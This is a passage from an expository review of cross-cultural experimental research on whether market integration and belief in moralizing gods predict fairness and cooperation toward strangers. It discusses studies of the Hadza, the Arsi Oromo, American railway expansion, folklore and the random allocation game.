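The bottom row compares someone in a community that buys none of its food and follows a local religion with someone in a community that buys all of it and follows a world religion. The predicted difference is 100 × 0.17 + 6.4 = 23.4 percentage points of the stake in the dictator game, 100 × 0.098 + 10.4 = 20.2 in the ultimatum game, and 100 × 0.11 + 0.45 = 11.45 in the third-party punishment game. These differences are between the two ends of the sample, and smaller changes in market integration predict much smaller ones. Moving from a community that buys 40 percent of its food to one that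 buys 60 percent raises the predicted dictator offer by only 20 × 0.17 = 3.4 points, or $1.70 of the $50 stake used in Missouri.

Fear of punishment probably does not explain why offers rise with market integration. The coefficient for market integration is largest in the dictator game, where nobody can punish. For the other two games, Henrich and colleagues added each population's average willingness to punish to the regression, and the coefficients for markets and religion stayed the same. The average offer fell from 37 percent in the dictator game to 32 percent in the third-party punishment game, although a third player who might impose a fine should, if anything, make the first player more generous. The link with religion also disappeared. Henrich and colleagues leave open why adding a punisher had these effects.

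### Why neighbours differ so much

Market integration is associated with half of the variation in average offers, but the full regression, with all nine variables, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in individual offers (R² is 0.10 in the dictator and third-party punishment games and 0.14 in the ultimatum game). Both results can hold because most of the variation in individual offers is between people who live in the same place.

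Among the Hadza, for example, the average dictator offer was 26 percent, but the standard deviation, a measure of how far individual offers typically lie from the average, was 25 points. One Hadza player might easily give nothing and the next give half, a larger difference than the 21 points between the Hadza and Missouri averages. The averages and standard deviations that Henrich and colleagues report imply that only about 11 percent of the variation in individual dictator offers lies between populations. In the first round, the figure for the ultimatum game was about 12 percent. Market integration has one value for a whole community, so it can't predict differences among the people in it and could never have accounted for much more than 11 percent of the individual variation. Half of 11 percent is between 5 and 6 percent. Age, wealth and the other personal variables could have raised the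 total, but they predicted little.

So the share of food a village buys predicts the village's average offer fairly well, but predicts any one villager's offer very poorly. This is consistent with the theory, which concerns shared norms, but it raises the question of how widely people shared them. A firm rule for dividing money with a stranger should make offers cluster, as they did among the Gusii, where the standard deviation was only 5 points. In most of the populations it was between 15 and 25, which suggests that many players had no settled rule for this situation, or had several and chose between them.

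### Punishment and the size of the community

Henrich and colleagues expected punishment to depend more on community size than on markets. They reasoned that reputation enforces norms less well as a community grows, so maintaining a norm in a large community requires many people willing to give something up to punish those who break it.

The team measured each player's willingness to punish by their minimum acceptable offer, the lowest offer, up to an even split, that the player would accept. Someone who rejects 0 and 10 percent but accepts 20 percent or more has a minimum acceptable offer of 20 percent, and someone who accepts every offer has a minimum of 0.

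With the other variables held at their averages, the statistical model predicts that the most common minimum acceptable offer rises from 0 (punishing nobody) in a community of 50 people to 50 percent (punishing anyone who offers less than half) in a community of 5,000. This holds in both the ultimatum game and the third-party punishment game. The communities studied ranged from 20 to 4,600 people, so 5,000 is just outside the data.

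The population averages support this more clearly in the third-party punishment game than in the ultimatum game. In the third-party punishment game, the three populations with typical communities of under 200 people had low minimums, averaging 4 percent in Yasawa, 8 percent among the Hadza and 10 percent among the Sursurunga. All five populations with communities of 1,500 people or more had higher ones, from 19 percent among the Samburu to 41 percent among the Gusii. In the ultimatum game, the Gusii and the Maragoli, whose communities have about 4,000 people, had the highest minimums, at 38 and 30 percent. Without them the pattern is hard to see, since the Samburu, with about 2,000 people to a community, averaged 6 percent and the Hadza, with about 40, averaged 17 percent. The Gusii and the Maragoli are both Kenyan farming peoples, and the same researcher ran the games in both places, so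 something else they have in common could explain their high minimums.

People in small communities may also hold back from punishing because they doubt it will stay secret and fear revenge. Henrich and colleagues largely accept this. In places such as Yasawa, players gave fairly but rarely punished, and the team notes that people in many small communities frown on open punishment because it can start a cycle of reprisals. They regard that disapproval as itself a local norm. This fits what Henrich saw in the Fijian village where neighbours looked away while someone robbed a family that worked on Sundays. The team also ran the games with American students from one small dormitory, where everyone was likely to meet again. These students punished about as much as students drawn from whole universities, so a small pool of acquaintances does not seem enough to discourage punishment.

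### Punishment in ethnographers' accounts

A game shows what one person will pay, alone and in private, to punish someone he cannot identify, but not how people deal with thieves and adulterers. Garfield, Fiorio and colleagues (2026), in *Third-party punishment is common across human societies but varies with socioecology*, studied that using ethnographers' accounts of 60 largely nonindustrial societies, one from each of 60 regions of the world. They searched an archive for passages on offences, sanctions and social control, and found 15,380. At least two of eight trained coders read each of 3,961 randomly chosen passages and recorded who punished whom and on whose behalf, producing 11,893 codings. Punishment meant anything done to an offender that left him worse off, from ridicule to execution.

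Second-party punishment is punishment by the victim. Garfield and colleagues divided third-party punishment by whether the punisher acted for a relative, a friend or ally, or the community in general. They counted a type as present in a society if at least two passages described it and two coders agreed on each.

| Type of punishment | Share of passages (%) | Share of societies (%) |
|---|---|---|
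| Second-party | 2.9 | 67.2 |
| Third-party, all kinds | 36.9 | 94.1 |
| Third-party, for the community | 25.1 | 92.9 |
| Third-party, for a friend or ally | 6.2 | 8.6 |
| Third-party, for a relative | 0.8 | 39.0 |

The table is evidence against the claim, made by some anthropologists, that punishment on behalf of the community is rare where there are no courts or police. Among the Mbuti, who forage in the Congo Basin, the camp punishes offenders with ridicule and ostracism. Among the Copper Inuit of the North American Arctic, an avenger is chosen after a killing to execute the killer. In preliminary coding of 1,176 texts describing punishment on behalf of the community, about 38 percent described formal institutions, 27 percent described enforcement without them, and the rest were unclear or described both.

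The percentages of passages need more caution because they cover only passages that already dealt with offences and sanctions, and so do not measure how often people punish in daily life. Ethnographers are also more likely to witness and write about a public beating than a quiet quarrel, which may be why so few passages describe victims punishing for themselves. The figure for friends and allies is especially uncertain, with an 80 percent interval from 1.3 to 25.1 percent.

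In the second round, third players in small communities rarely paid to punish, but the games gave them no chance to talk the matter over or act together. In the accounts that Garfield and colleagues collected, communities mostly punish collectively. So although people in small communities seem rarely to punish alone and at their own expense, the Hadza and the Tsimane may have ways of dealing with offenders that the game could not detect.

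Garfield and colleagues also cast doubt on community size as the cause. Considered alone, a one-standard-deviation increase in size went with about 19 percent higher odds that a passage described punishment on behalf of the community. This link disappeared once the analysis included other features of a society, such as how specialized its occupations and political offices were. Specialization was still positively linked to such punishment, though its 90 percent interval just included zero. The link was firmer for second-party punishment, in which victims punish for themselves. The odds that a passage described it fell by about 27 percent with each standard deviation of specialization. Punishment on behalf of relatives was somewhat more common where dense kin ties organized social life. Large communities may therefore punish more because they have chiefs, courts and police, and people who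 grow up with these may get used to the idea that outsiders to a quarrel should step in. The 2010 regressions could not test this because none of their controls measured political organization.

### High offers and little trade in New Guinea

The Au bought only 1 percent of their food but offered 41 percent in the dictator game, contrary to the market account. They and the neighbouring Gnau had also stood out in the first round for refusing offers of more than half almost as often as low ones.

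Henrich and colleagues trace both habits to gift-giving. In much of New Guinea, anyone who accepts a gift, even an unwanted one, has to reciprocate whenever the giver chooses, and a large gift puts the receiver in an inferior position. A generous offer from a stranger may look like the start of a burdensome obligation. For the second round, the team deliberately added another gift-giving people from Papua New Guinea, the Sursurunga, who live far from the Au. They too made high offers and rejected some of them.

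The researchers deserve credit for seeking out a case likely to count against them. Market integration goes along with 58 percent of the variation in average dictator offers when the Sursurunga are left out, and 71 percent when the Au are left out instead. Henrich and colleagues reasonably point out that gift-giving societies are overrepresented in the sample, at two out of fifteen. But the Au and the Sursurunga show that people can make high offers without much of a market for food. They also show that a high offer can have different meanings. Someone in Missouri who gives half may think an even split is fair, while an Au player who gives nearly as much may be following a custom that places others in his debt. Similarly, Deb's warning against reading low offers as a lack of fairness applies to the Hadza, who make low offers but share their meat.

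### Whether players believed that their choices were secret

Concern for reputation can't easily explain the differences between populations. Players may be more generous if they doubt that their choices are secret, but outside New Guinea, people in small villages, who have the least experience of anonymity, generally gave less.

Players may also have wanted to impress the researcher, and people in market societies may have cared more about this. The team tested this possibility in four populations by hiding players' choices even from the researcher. Carolyn Lesorogol and Jean Ensminger, whose results Ensminger and Henrich summarize, found that the extra secrecy mattered little among the Orma and the Samburu and rather more in Missouri. Henrich and colleagues report that it also had some effect among the Sanquianga in Colombia. They suggest that people care what their compatriots think of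 them, since researchers from the players' own country ran the games in Missouri and Colombia, while outsiders ran most of the others. They also argue that elaborate secrecy can itself suggest to players that the researcher expects them to be selfish.

Both suggestions are plausible, but they don't fully remove the problem. Missouri and the Sanquianga had the two highest average offers in the study, and both are near the top for market integration. If part of their generosity was meant for the researcher, the true link between markets and fairness is weaker than the coefficient of 0.17 implies. The results from the Orma and the Samburu provide some reassurance, because both groups buy about 70 percent of their food and gave 40 percent or more with or without the added secrecy. In the first round, Henrich and colleagues also found that offers did not depend on how many months the researcher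 had lived in the community.

### The link with world religions

The religion result is much less secure than the market result. When Henrich and colleagues adjusted for continent, the market coefficient for all offers together rose from 0.12 to 0.16, but the religion coefficient fell from about 6 points to 0.3, which is nearly zero.

Adjusting for continent removes much of the contrast on which the religion estimate depends, because the participants who were neither Christian nor Muslim came mostly from a few populations, chiefly in Africa. They made up 11 percent of the sample and included all of the Hadza and about a third of the Samburu.

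Henrich and colleagues replied with two further analyses. Within Africa alone, which excludes differences between continents, followers of a world religion offered 6.4 points more (p = 0.026). In the populations where a substantial number of people followed no world religion, the difference was about 7 points (p = 0.017). However, both analyses include the Hadza, who differ from everyone else in the sample in many other ways, such as living in small nomadic camps and owning almost no productive property. Some of the apparent effect of religion could be a difference between the Hadza and other people, even after the adjustments for market integration and community size.

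Membership is also a poor measure of what people believe. Many of the Christians and Muslims in these villages had added God to their existing beliefs in ancestors, ghosts and forest spirits, and the survey did not ask whether they thought any of these beings watched how people treat strangers. Henrich and colleagues rightly say that conclusions about religion "must remain quite tentative".

### Comparing populations instead of neighbours

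Many economists would want the analysis to include fixed effects, which give each population its own baseline. Suppose people in one village buy about 10 percent of their food and offer 30 percent of the stake, while people in another buy 90 percent and offer 45 percent. The baselines account for the 15-point difference between the villages, so the analysis tests only whether, within each village, households that buy more food also offer more. This helps keep other differences between the villages, such as their history or schools, from being mistaken for an effect of market integration.

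Henrich and colleagues deliberately left out fixed effects. They argue that neighbours share norms, so most differences in norms lie between populations, and fixed effects would remove the differences they set out to study. At some sites they also had only a community average for market integration, so they could not compare households within the community. Where they had household figures, they split each household's market integration into the community average and the household's distance from that average. Only the community average predicted offers, and households that bought much more food than their neighbours were no more generous.

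If buying and selling taught each person to be fair, the people who bought the most should have been fairer than others in their village. They weren't, so any effect of markets probably works through the whole community's expectations. But we would see the same result if markets had no effect and some other feature of the community made people fair. Henrich and colleagues expect purchased calories to reflect other institutions as well, including the strength of the rule of law. Fairness may also have come first, because traders prefer to go where people will not cheat them.

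## Whether markets cause fairness toward strangers

Philosophers debated whether trade makes people fair long before researchers ran dictator games. Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that commerce softens barbaric ways, and Adam Smith took a similar view. According to this *doux commerce* ("gentle commerce") hypothesis, people who live by trade learn to be honest and civil because nobody wants to deal with a cheat. The opposing hypothesis, going back to Karl Marx and Thorstein Veblen, is that markets breed envy and corruption.

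### Markets that grew out of army camps

*Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi 2024, a working paper last revised in 2025) tests these hypotheses with a natural experiment in the Bale Mountains of Ethiopia. The Arsi Oromo, who herd livestock there, had no towns or trading centres until the emperor Menelik conquered them in the late nineteenth century and built military camps to keep control. Hundreds of soldiers moved in with their families, and people began to trade around the camps. The markets remained after Menelik died in 1913 and the camps lost their military purpose.

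Menelik chose the sites for defence. They lie on a high plateau between mountains, a gorge and the Rift Valley, away from the trade routes and coffee forests of the time. Some Arsi settlements are therefore nearer to the markets by chance, rather than because markets arose where people were already unusually honest or keen to trade. Even now, no roads connect the settlements to the markets, and people walk one to five hours to get there.

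Rustagi compared people who belong to the same clan and use the same market but live at different distances from it. The study covered 52 groups of about 26 households each, and 720 people from these groups played a public goods game in pairs. Each player received 6 birr and chose how much to put into a shared pot, which the experimenter multiplied by 1.5 and split equally. If both put in everything, each ended with 9 birr. If one put in everything and the other nothing, the contributor ended with 4.50 birr and the other player with 10.50.

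Players also stated how much they would contribute for each amount their partner might contribute, from 0 to 6 birr. A conditional cooperator is someone who gives more when the partner gives more. Rustagi scored this tendency with a rank correlation, so a player who always matches the partner scores 1 and a player who never contributes scores 0. Because players answered for every possible contribution, the score doesn't depend on how generous they expect a partner to be.

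The groups also manage their forests in common, which gave Rustagi two measures from outside the game, the time people spent patrolling the forest and whether the group had written rules limiting grazing, which protect young trees. Patrolling is a free-rider problem too, because everyone in a group gains from a patrol and nobody checks who turns up. The table shows how much lower each measure was with an extra 1.11 hours of walking (one standard deviation), after adjusting for altitude, group size, education, inequality and other features.

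| Measure | Average | Change with 1.11 more hours of walking |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperation score | 0.50 | −0.18 |
| Forest patrols, hours a month | 27.8 | −6 |
| Households reporting a grazing rule | 45% | −19 points |
| Length of grazing ban, months a year | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Contribution without knowing the partner's, out of 6 birr | 2.05 | −0.6 |
| Contribution expected from the partner, out of 6 birr | 2.7 | −0.65 |

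These differences are large and don't depend much on the choice of controls. An earlier version of the paper, *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi, 2023), used slightly different controls and estimated drops of 0.16 for conditional cooperation, 6 hours for patrols and 22 points for grazing rules.

It seems unlikely that cooperative people moved closer to the markets. Arsi men usually stay on the land where their ancestors are buried. Elders reported that only 1.37 percent of household heads had left their group in the previous six decades, all for large cities. Groups near markets are no larger or more densely settled than the rest. The results also hold after adjusting for distance to government offices, schools and mosques.

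It is less clear that the results concern strangers. Forest patrols keep outsiders away, so they measure cooperation within a group, partly against other people. Groups near a market may have more intruders to guard against, although adjusting for forest type and tree cover barely changed the estimates in the 2023 version. The game is better evidence about strangers, because players did not know who their partner was. The partner could be from another hamlet in the area, but many players may have pictured a neighbour.

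### How a clan can answer for its members

The main goods in these markets are cattle, horses, donkeys, sheep and goats. A buyer cannot easily tell whether an animal is healthy, but the seller knows how much milk a cow gives and whether she has been ill. No vet inspects the animals, buyers pay cash on the spot, and people don't go to the police over a cow. The market at Dodola brings about 5,000 people together for four hours, so a buyer whose cow dies a few months later has little chance of finding the seller.

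Rustagi discussed two stories about such a sale with eight to ten people in each group. In one, Ibsaa knowingly sells sick cows to Barentu. People who lived far from markets said they mostly traded with acquaintances, and that a cheat would lose his reputation and his place at weddings and funerals. People near markets mostly traded with strangers, and some laughed at the idea that Barentu might find Ibsaa and get his money back. They said trade in the market depended on trust. For each extra 1.11 hours of walking to a market, a group was about 40 percentage points less likely to trade mainly with strangers and about 40 points less likely to agree that markets teach people not to cheat.

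People in a group discussion may follow the first speaker, and asking whether markets teach honesty encourages them to say yes. These biases would not explain why groups near markets and groups far from them answered the same question so differently. That difference might only mean that people who seldom go to market had less to say about it.

Traders near markets rely on community responsibility as well as trust. Under this arrangement, a whole community answers for the wrongs of its members. When two Arsi who don't know each other meet, they first ask about each other's clan. A buyer who never learned the seller's name can therefore still warn others about his clan, and they can refuse to trade with it. The Arsi identify traders from other peoples by language, accent and appearance. Rustagi reports that people invoke community responsibility only if an animal sickens or dies soon after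 the sale, so buyers cannot blame a seller for their own neglect.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a seller makes an extra 2,000 birr by passing off a sick cow as healthy. Buyers hear of it and avoid his clan for a while, which costs each of its 100 members 50 birr. The seller is still 1,950 birr ahead, so the boycott alone doesn't deter him. But it costs the clan 5,000 birr in total, and his relatives can find him and have ways to deal with him. Community responsibility thus turns a problem between strangers into one between relatives. It works only if the clan can discipline its members and people tell the truth about which clan they belong to. Rustagi argues that lying must be rare, since otherwise the custom would have died out.

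Fear of the clan cannot explain the results of the game, because partners were anonymous and could not punish each other. People near markets seem to have come to value honest dealing for its own sake, or at least to deal honestly out of habit. Distance from a market had about the same effect on young and old, although older people had spent more years going to market. Children may therefore pick up the local habit from the people around them. This would fit Henrich and colleagues' finding that a community's purchases predict offers, while a household's own purchases do not.

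### Cattle compared with pots and boots

If hidden quality creates the need for honesty, markets for goods that buyers can inspect should matter less. Three other markets in the area sell mainly metal utensils, textiles and rubber boots, whose flaws buyers can see. People who lived farther from these markets were no less cooperative, patrolled no less and had no fewer grazing rules. Yet people near these markets, like people near the livestock markets, visited more often and were more prosperous. Rustagi concludes that neither wealth nor contact with outsiders explains the effect of the livestock markets.

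The comparison is imperfect. People patrolled about three hours more a month for each extra hour of walking to a utensil market, and had slightly longer grazing bans, which the theory does not predict. Menelik did not choose the sites of these markets, so their locations may be related to something else that affects cooperation.

Another comparison avoids that problem by looking at two days in the same market. The livestock markets sell animals on the first day and mostly other goods on the second. People who went more often on the first day had higher conditional cooperation scores, but second-day visits were almost unrelated to the scores. Visits on both days were about equally related to grazing rules. Hidden quality is a plausible explanation for the cooperation result, but so is the number of strangers or the amount of money at stake, because the first day draws a bigger crowd and animals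 are worth much more than goods such as pots. People also choose how often to go, so the link may not be causal.

### Hadza near a market village

The Hadza bought none of their food in the 2010 study, but tourists, traders and missionaries have reached more and more of their camps. Stagnaro, Stibbard-Hawkes and Apicella, in *Do religious and market-based institutions promote cooperation in Hadza hunter-gatherers?*, report on 172 people from 15 camps who took part in 2014.

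Each person divided ten tokens four times, and each token was worth a quarter of a cup of maize. In two of the divisions, they split the tokens between themselves and an outsider. In the other two, they split the tokens between someone from their own camp and an outsider and kept nothing. The outsider was either a Hadza from a distant camp or a Datoga, a member of a herding people who have long competed with the Hadza for resources, sometimes violently.

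| Average tokens given to the outsider, out of 10 | Camps near the market village | Remote camps |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza from a distant camp | 1.52 | 1.52 |
| Datoga | 1.10 | 0.72 |

Hadza near the village of Mangola, where they trade and earn money from tourists, were no more generous to other Hadza than Hadza elsewhere were, but they gave the Datoga about 50 percent more. The increase was 0.38 tokens, worth roughly a tenth of a cup of maize. Their smaller bias against the Datoga is unlikely to be due to chance, although the 95 percent interval for the increase in giving to the Datoga just includes zero.

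Everyone in the study was Hadza, so differences between societies cannot explain the result. But Stagnaro and colleagues point out that people with less bias against outsiders may have moved closer to the village, and that people there may be more used to non-Hadza. They also had not planned this analysis when they collected the data.

The links with religion were weaker. People who had met missionaries more often described Haine, the Hadza god, as one who knows what people do and punishes them, but they gave slightly less than others (1.13 tokens against 1.34). Believing in Haine as such a god was only weakly linked to giving, and the estimate was very uncertain. People who mentioned a god, a soul, heaven or hell when asked what happens after death gave more (1.30 tokens against 0.93), but this difference shrank after adjustment for camp and personal characteristics and could be due to chance.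 Missionaries often bring food, so some people may have said what they thought visitors wanted to hear.

Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, tested honesty instead of generosity in rule-breaking experiments with 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland. In such experiments, players can break a rule in private to gain money, and researchers can detect cheating only from many players' combined results. People whose work tied them more closely to the market were more honest. As Posch and Raz (2024) note in *Markets Make Humans WEIRDer*, this is a correlation between occupation and honesty. People choose their work, and employers may avoid those they distrust, so honest people could have ended up in market jobs without the jobs making them honest.

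### Railways and children's names

The American railway network grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to about 238,000 in 1920. Posch and Raz used this expansion to measure each county's market access, meaning how easily its residents could trade with people in other counties. Railway companies may have preferred counties that were already prosperous or open to outsiders, so comparing counties with and without new lines would be misleading. Posch and Raz therefore held local railways constant to isolate the changes in access that came from track laid far away. For example, if a company built a faster line from Chicago to the east coast, a farming county that already had a line to Chicago could sell to more people, although nothing had changed within the county.

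One measure was the names parents gave their children, which can reflect a local or a national identity. Another was how often people married within their own community. Where market access grew, names became less local and fewer people married within their community.

They also followed families who moved, comparing the names of children born before the move with those of siblings born after it. They then compared the change in families who moved to counties with better market access with the change in families who moved to counties with worse access. Names became less local within about a year of a move to better access, and the difference lasted at least a decade. It appeared among people in farming, wholesale, transport and other industries involved in trade with distant markets, but not among people in work unrelated to commerce. The county's schools and newspapers are therefore less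 likely to explain the change, because people in both kinds of work shared them.

The names parents choose are only indirect evidence of how fairly they treat strangers. Parents with better connections may hear more names, and a family may move because its outlook is already changing. Better legal institutions also remained a possible explanation in the 2024 draft, since courts improve with trade and may themselves make people more willing to deal with strangers.

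*Doux Commerce* (Posch and Raz 2025), the later version, adds evidence from newspapers, elections, tax records and patents. It reports that market access increased trust and cooperation with people outside the family and reduced support among relatives. Migrants to counties that gained access became more open to strangers after they arrived, rather than having been more open beforehand. Both of the old hypotheses may therefore be partly right, since the growth in trade that made Americans more cooperative with strangers also seems to have reduced the help they gave their kin.

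### Trade in folktales

*Market exposure and human morality* (Enke, 2023) uses folklore to cover far more societies. The folklorist Yuri Berezkin had catalogued 2,564 motifs, each a short summary of a story, image or lesson, and recorded which societies had them. In the motifs of 943 preindustrial groups, Enke counted concepts related to trade and money, and concepts related to helping, trust, and emotions such as guilt and shame. He also measured universalism, meaning how much the tales emphasize values such as fairness and tolerance compared with values such as family and obedience.

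In societies where market concepts were one standard deviation more common, concepts of helping were 0.29 standard deviations more common. The figures were 0.41 for trust, 0.40 for universalism and 0.44 for moral emotions. The links also held when Enke compared only societies less than 100 kilometres apart. Education, another sign of modernization, was associated with less universalism, so the pattern doesn't seem to reflect modernization in general.

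Enke acknowledges that counting concepts leaves out what happens in a story. A tale about a merchant who betrays a friend's trust could raise a society's scores for both markets and trust. The values in a society's tales may also differ from how its people behave.

To separate cause from effect, Enke used two instrumental variables, closeness to ancient trade routes and ecological diversity. Both affect how much a society trades. Ecological diversity does so because people in forests and people on grasslands have different goods to exchange. If these factors affect morals only through trade, as the method assumes, any moral differences they predict are effects of trade. With this method, the link with universalism grew from about 0.4 to between 1.3 and 1.8. The link with trust was no longer statistically significant when Enke compared societies within the same modern country.

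Such a large increase may arise because folklore is a noisy measure of trade, since noise makes the simpler estimates too small. But trade routes may also have changed morals in other ways. Traders carried religions as well as goods, and Enke followed research on the spread of Islam when he measured distance to trade routes. In his data, societies that believed in a moralizing god also scored higher on all four moral measures. Ecological diversity gave similar results when used alone, which is somewhat reassuring, but it too could have affected morals in ways other than through trade. The study is good evidence that trade and universal values often go together and weaker evidence that trade produced the values.

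### Harm to people outside the deal

Laboratory evidence on whether markets erode morals is disputed. Falk and Szech (2013), in *Morals and Markets*, concluded from an experiment that markets erode moral values when a trade harms a third party, such as an animal. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, replied that repeated play, not the market, caused the erosion, according to Rustagi's summary of the exchange.

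Repetition could have this effect in any setting. Suppose someone has a 90 percent chance of turning down a harmful but profitable offer each time it comes up. The chance of turning down ten in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If people in a market face ten offers and people outside it face one, the market will look corrupting even though nobody's values have changed. A fair comparison has to give both groups the same number of offers.

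Even if markets did make people more careless about third parties, this would not contradict the Ethiopian results. A cattle seller has a reason to be honest with a buyer, because the buyer can walk away or complain about the seller's clan. An animal or a child labourer has no such power over the people who profit from the harm done to them. Trade could therefore make people fairer to their trading partners without making them kinder to anyone else. The small difference in how Hadza treated the Datoga hints that the effect may extend beyond trading partners, because the Datoga in that study were not trading with anyone and could do nothing in return.

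### Which features of a market matter

Trade alone does not seem to be enough to make people cooperate with strangers. Arsi herders who live far from markets also buy and sell cattle, but mostly with people they know, and they are less cooperative in anonymous games. Herders near markets differ in that they regularly trade with strangers, and both sides gain if the deal is honest.

The opportunity to cheat may also help build trust. In an experiment that Rustagi describes, Kollock (1994) randomly assigned people to trade goods of either certain or uncertain quality, with nobody to enforce their agreements. Trust was higher among those trading goods of uncertain quality. Each honest sale gives buyers a reason to trust the seller if they can't check the goods themselves, but if they can, the seller's honesty makes no difference and they learn nothing about it.

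Enforcement seems to affect whom people trust. *Market Institutions and the Evolution of Culture* describes an experiment with two markets, one that automatically enforced every contract and one in which traders could break their agreements. People in the market with enforcement came to treat one another more or less alike, while those in the other came to distinguish trustworthy partners from untrustworthy ones. General trust was the same in both markets.

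This suggests that people learn to be selective in an unpoliced market, which fits the Ethiopian case. Asking about a stranger's clan helps people decide whether to trust him, and a conditional cooperator gives only if the partner does. Both are more guarded than giving half of one's money to an unknown person in a dictator game, so the Ethiopian results support only part of the market account. The American results suggest that trade can widen cooperation without weak enforcement, since it also did so in a country with working courts.

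Competition might make people less fair. A seller who has to match the prices of dishonest rivals may feel pressure to cheat too, and Rustagi cites several economists who expect competition to encourage unethical behaviour. None of the field studies here separates the effect of competition from the effect of trading with strangers.

Rustagi suggests a more direct test of what markets do. Researchers could make markets easier to reach for some randomly chosen communities, for example by building roads, and then see whether people there become more cooperative.

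## Belief in gods who watch and punish, and generosity to distant believers

If nobody could ever find out that a cattle seller near Dodola had passed off a sick cow as healthy, neither his clan nor his customers could punish him. According to the religious account, he might still deal fairly because he expects a god to see what he does. The argument has four steps:

1. People behave better when they think someone is watching them.
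2. Many people believe in gods who watch how people treat one another and punish misconduct.
3. This belief makes them fairer to others who share their faith, including people they will never meet.
4. Groups with such a belief can therefore cooperate on a larger scale, and they grow at the expense of other groups.

Experiments and interviews can test all of this except the growth of groups, which is a historical question. The 2010 link between world religions and higher offers helps little here because it concerns membership in a religion rather than belief.

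### What a moralizing god has to do

In the one-time meeting described earlier, a person ends with 2 points if she helps and 3 if she cheats. Fear of a god will make her help if it adds an expected loss of more than 1 point to cheating. Suppose she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the god will see her cheat, a 50 percent chance that he minds people cheating strangers, and a 50 percent chance that he punishes what he minds. The punishment is an illness as bad as losing 10 points. Her expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2 points, so she helps, even though she thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that she would be punished for cheating.

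The phrase "moralizing god" combines several beliefs that the example keeps apart. Monitoring means that the god pays attention to what people do. Breadth of knowledge is how much he can know, which might be only what happens in one valley or might include a distant city and people's private thoughts. Moral concern means that he minds when people harm one another, and not only when they neglect a ritual. Punishment means that he acts on that concern. The example multiplies the chances of these together, so a god who lacks any one of them gives the person in the example no reason to help. A thief, for instance, has no reason to fear a god who sees every theft but doesn't mind it.

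People also believe that ancestor spirits and karma punish wrongdoing, but in different ways from gods who watch and punish. Ancestors are dead members of a particular family or community, so people may fear their punishment for wronging a relative but not for wronging a stranger. In Hindu and Buddhist thought, karma is a process by which actions bring good or bad consequences in this life or a later one, without any need for a god to watch or take offence. Hindus in the experiments below answered questions about Shiva, and Siberian Buddhists answered questions about a god called Buddha Burgan, so the results don't show whether belief in karma has similar effects.

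The public goods games with and without reputation showed that people behave better when a human observer can reward or punish them. It is much less clear that feeling watched is enough by itself. Purzycki, Willard and colleagues, in *The Moralization Bias of Gods' Minds*, describe the evidence on artificial observers, such as pictures of eyes, as mixed. This matters less for the religious account than it may seem, because believers think that a god, unlike a picture, can punish them, for example by making them ill.

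### A coin game that lets people cheat in private

A player who keeps all the money in a dictator game is ungenerous but breaks no rule. To measure whether people follow a rule when they could profit by breaking it, researchers use the random allocation game:

1. A player sits alone with 30 coins, two cups and a die with two colours, say black and white. Each cup has a label for the person who will get the money. One might be for the player herself and the other for an unnamed member of her religion in a distant village.
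2. For each coin, she picks one of the cups in her mind and then rolls the die.
3. If the die lands on black, she is supposed to put the coin in the cup she picked. If it lands on white, she is supposed to put it in the other cup.
4. She repeats this until she has used all the coins, and the researchers later pay out whatever each cup contains.

Whichever cup she has in mind, each coin has a 50 percent chance of going to the distant believer, so honest players put an average of 15 coins in that cup. A player who wants more for herself can ignore the die, or tell herself she was thinking of the other cup. Even someone who saw every roll couldn't catch her, because she chose the cup in her head.

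We can learn very little from one player's count, because about one honest player in twenty would put 10 or fewer coins in the distant believer's cup by chance. In a large group, luck mostly evens out. A hundred honest players would put about 1,500 of their 3,000 coins in the distant cups, and only about one such group in forty would put in fewer than 1,446. If the cups held 1,350, we could be confident that some players had favoured themselves, by about 150 coins in total, but we couldn't tell which players.

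### Results from eight societies, then fifteen

In *Moralistic gods, supernatural punishment and the expansion of human sociality*, Purzycki, Apicella and colleagues (2016) used this game with 591 people in eight societies. The sites, listed in *Cross-cultural dataset for the evolution of religion and morality project*, included Hadza camps, Hindu communities in Fiji and Mauritius, and two communities on the island of Tanna in Vanuatu, one Christian and one that follows traditional gods. People who believed more strongly that their god watches and punishes favoured themselves and their own community less when the other cup belonged to a distant believer.

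*Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019) added new sites and players, bringing the total to 2,228 people, and a dictator game in which players divided 10 coins between two cups however they liked. Players at the new sites included herders in Kenya and city dwellers in India and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Two assistants at one site had invented data, so the team discarded everything those two had collected, which covered 72 people.

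At each site, the researchers first asked about 20 people to name and rank their gods and spirits. From the answers they chose one god who was relatively concerned with how people treat one another and, where they could, a "local god" who was less concerned. After the games, players answered four yes-or-no questions about whether the first god could and would watch people and punish them. Someone who said yes to three of the four scored 0.75.

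The table gives Lang and colleagues' estimates for a player who scored 1, compared with a player at the same site who scored 0. An odds ratio above 1, or a positive number of coins, means the person with the second cup got more. The 95 percent intervals are in brackets.

| First cup and second cup | Random allocation game, odds ratio | Dictator game, coins out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Self and distant believer | 1.26 (1.06 to 1.49) | +1.25 (0.25 to 2.24) |
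| Local believer and distant believer | 1.22 (1.03 to 1.45) | +0.89 (0.07 to 1.70) |
| Self and outsider | 1.08 (0.79 to 1.49) | +1.23 (0.08 to 2.39) |
| Distant believer and outsider | 0.90 (0.66 to 1.24) | −0.33 (−1.20 to 0.54) |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose people who score 0 put 45 percent of their coins in the distant believer's cup, or 13.5 out of 30. Their odds are 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. Multiplying these odds by 1.26 gives 1.03, which is a chance of about 51 percent, or 15.2 coins. With the belief, then, the distant believer gets 1.7 more coins, well under a tenth of a day's wage. The difference is larger in the dictator game, at about an eighth of the money.

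Unlike the 2010 regressions, these estimates include fixed effects for each site, so differences between the Hadza and city dwellers cannot create the link between belief and giving. Lang and colleagues also adjusted for age, sex, number of children, worry about having enough food or money, and how close players felt to the people they were giving to. Believing that the god rewards people did not predict giving to distant believers in either game, and neither did believing that the local god watches and punishes or players' view of the police. If pious people were simply nicer, or said yes to every question, we might expect their answers about rewards to predict giving too.

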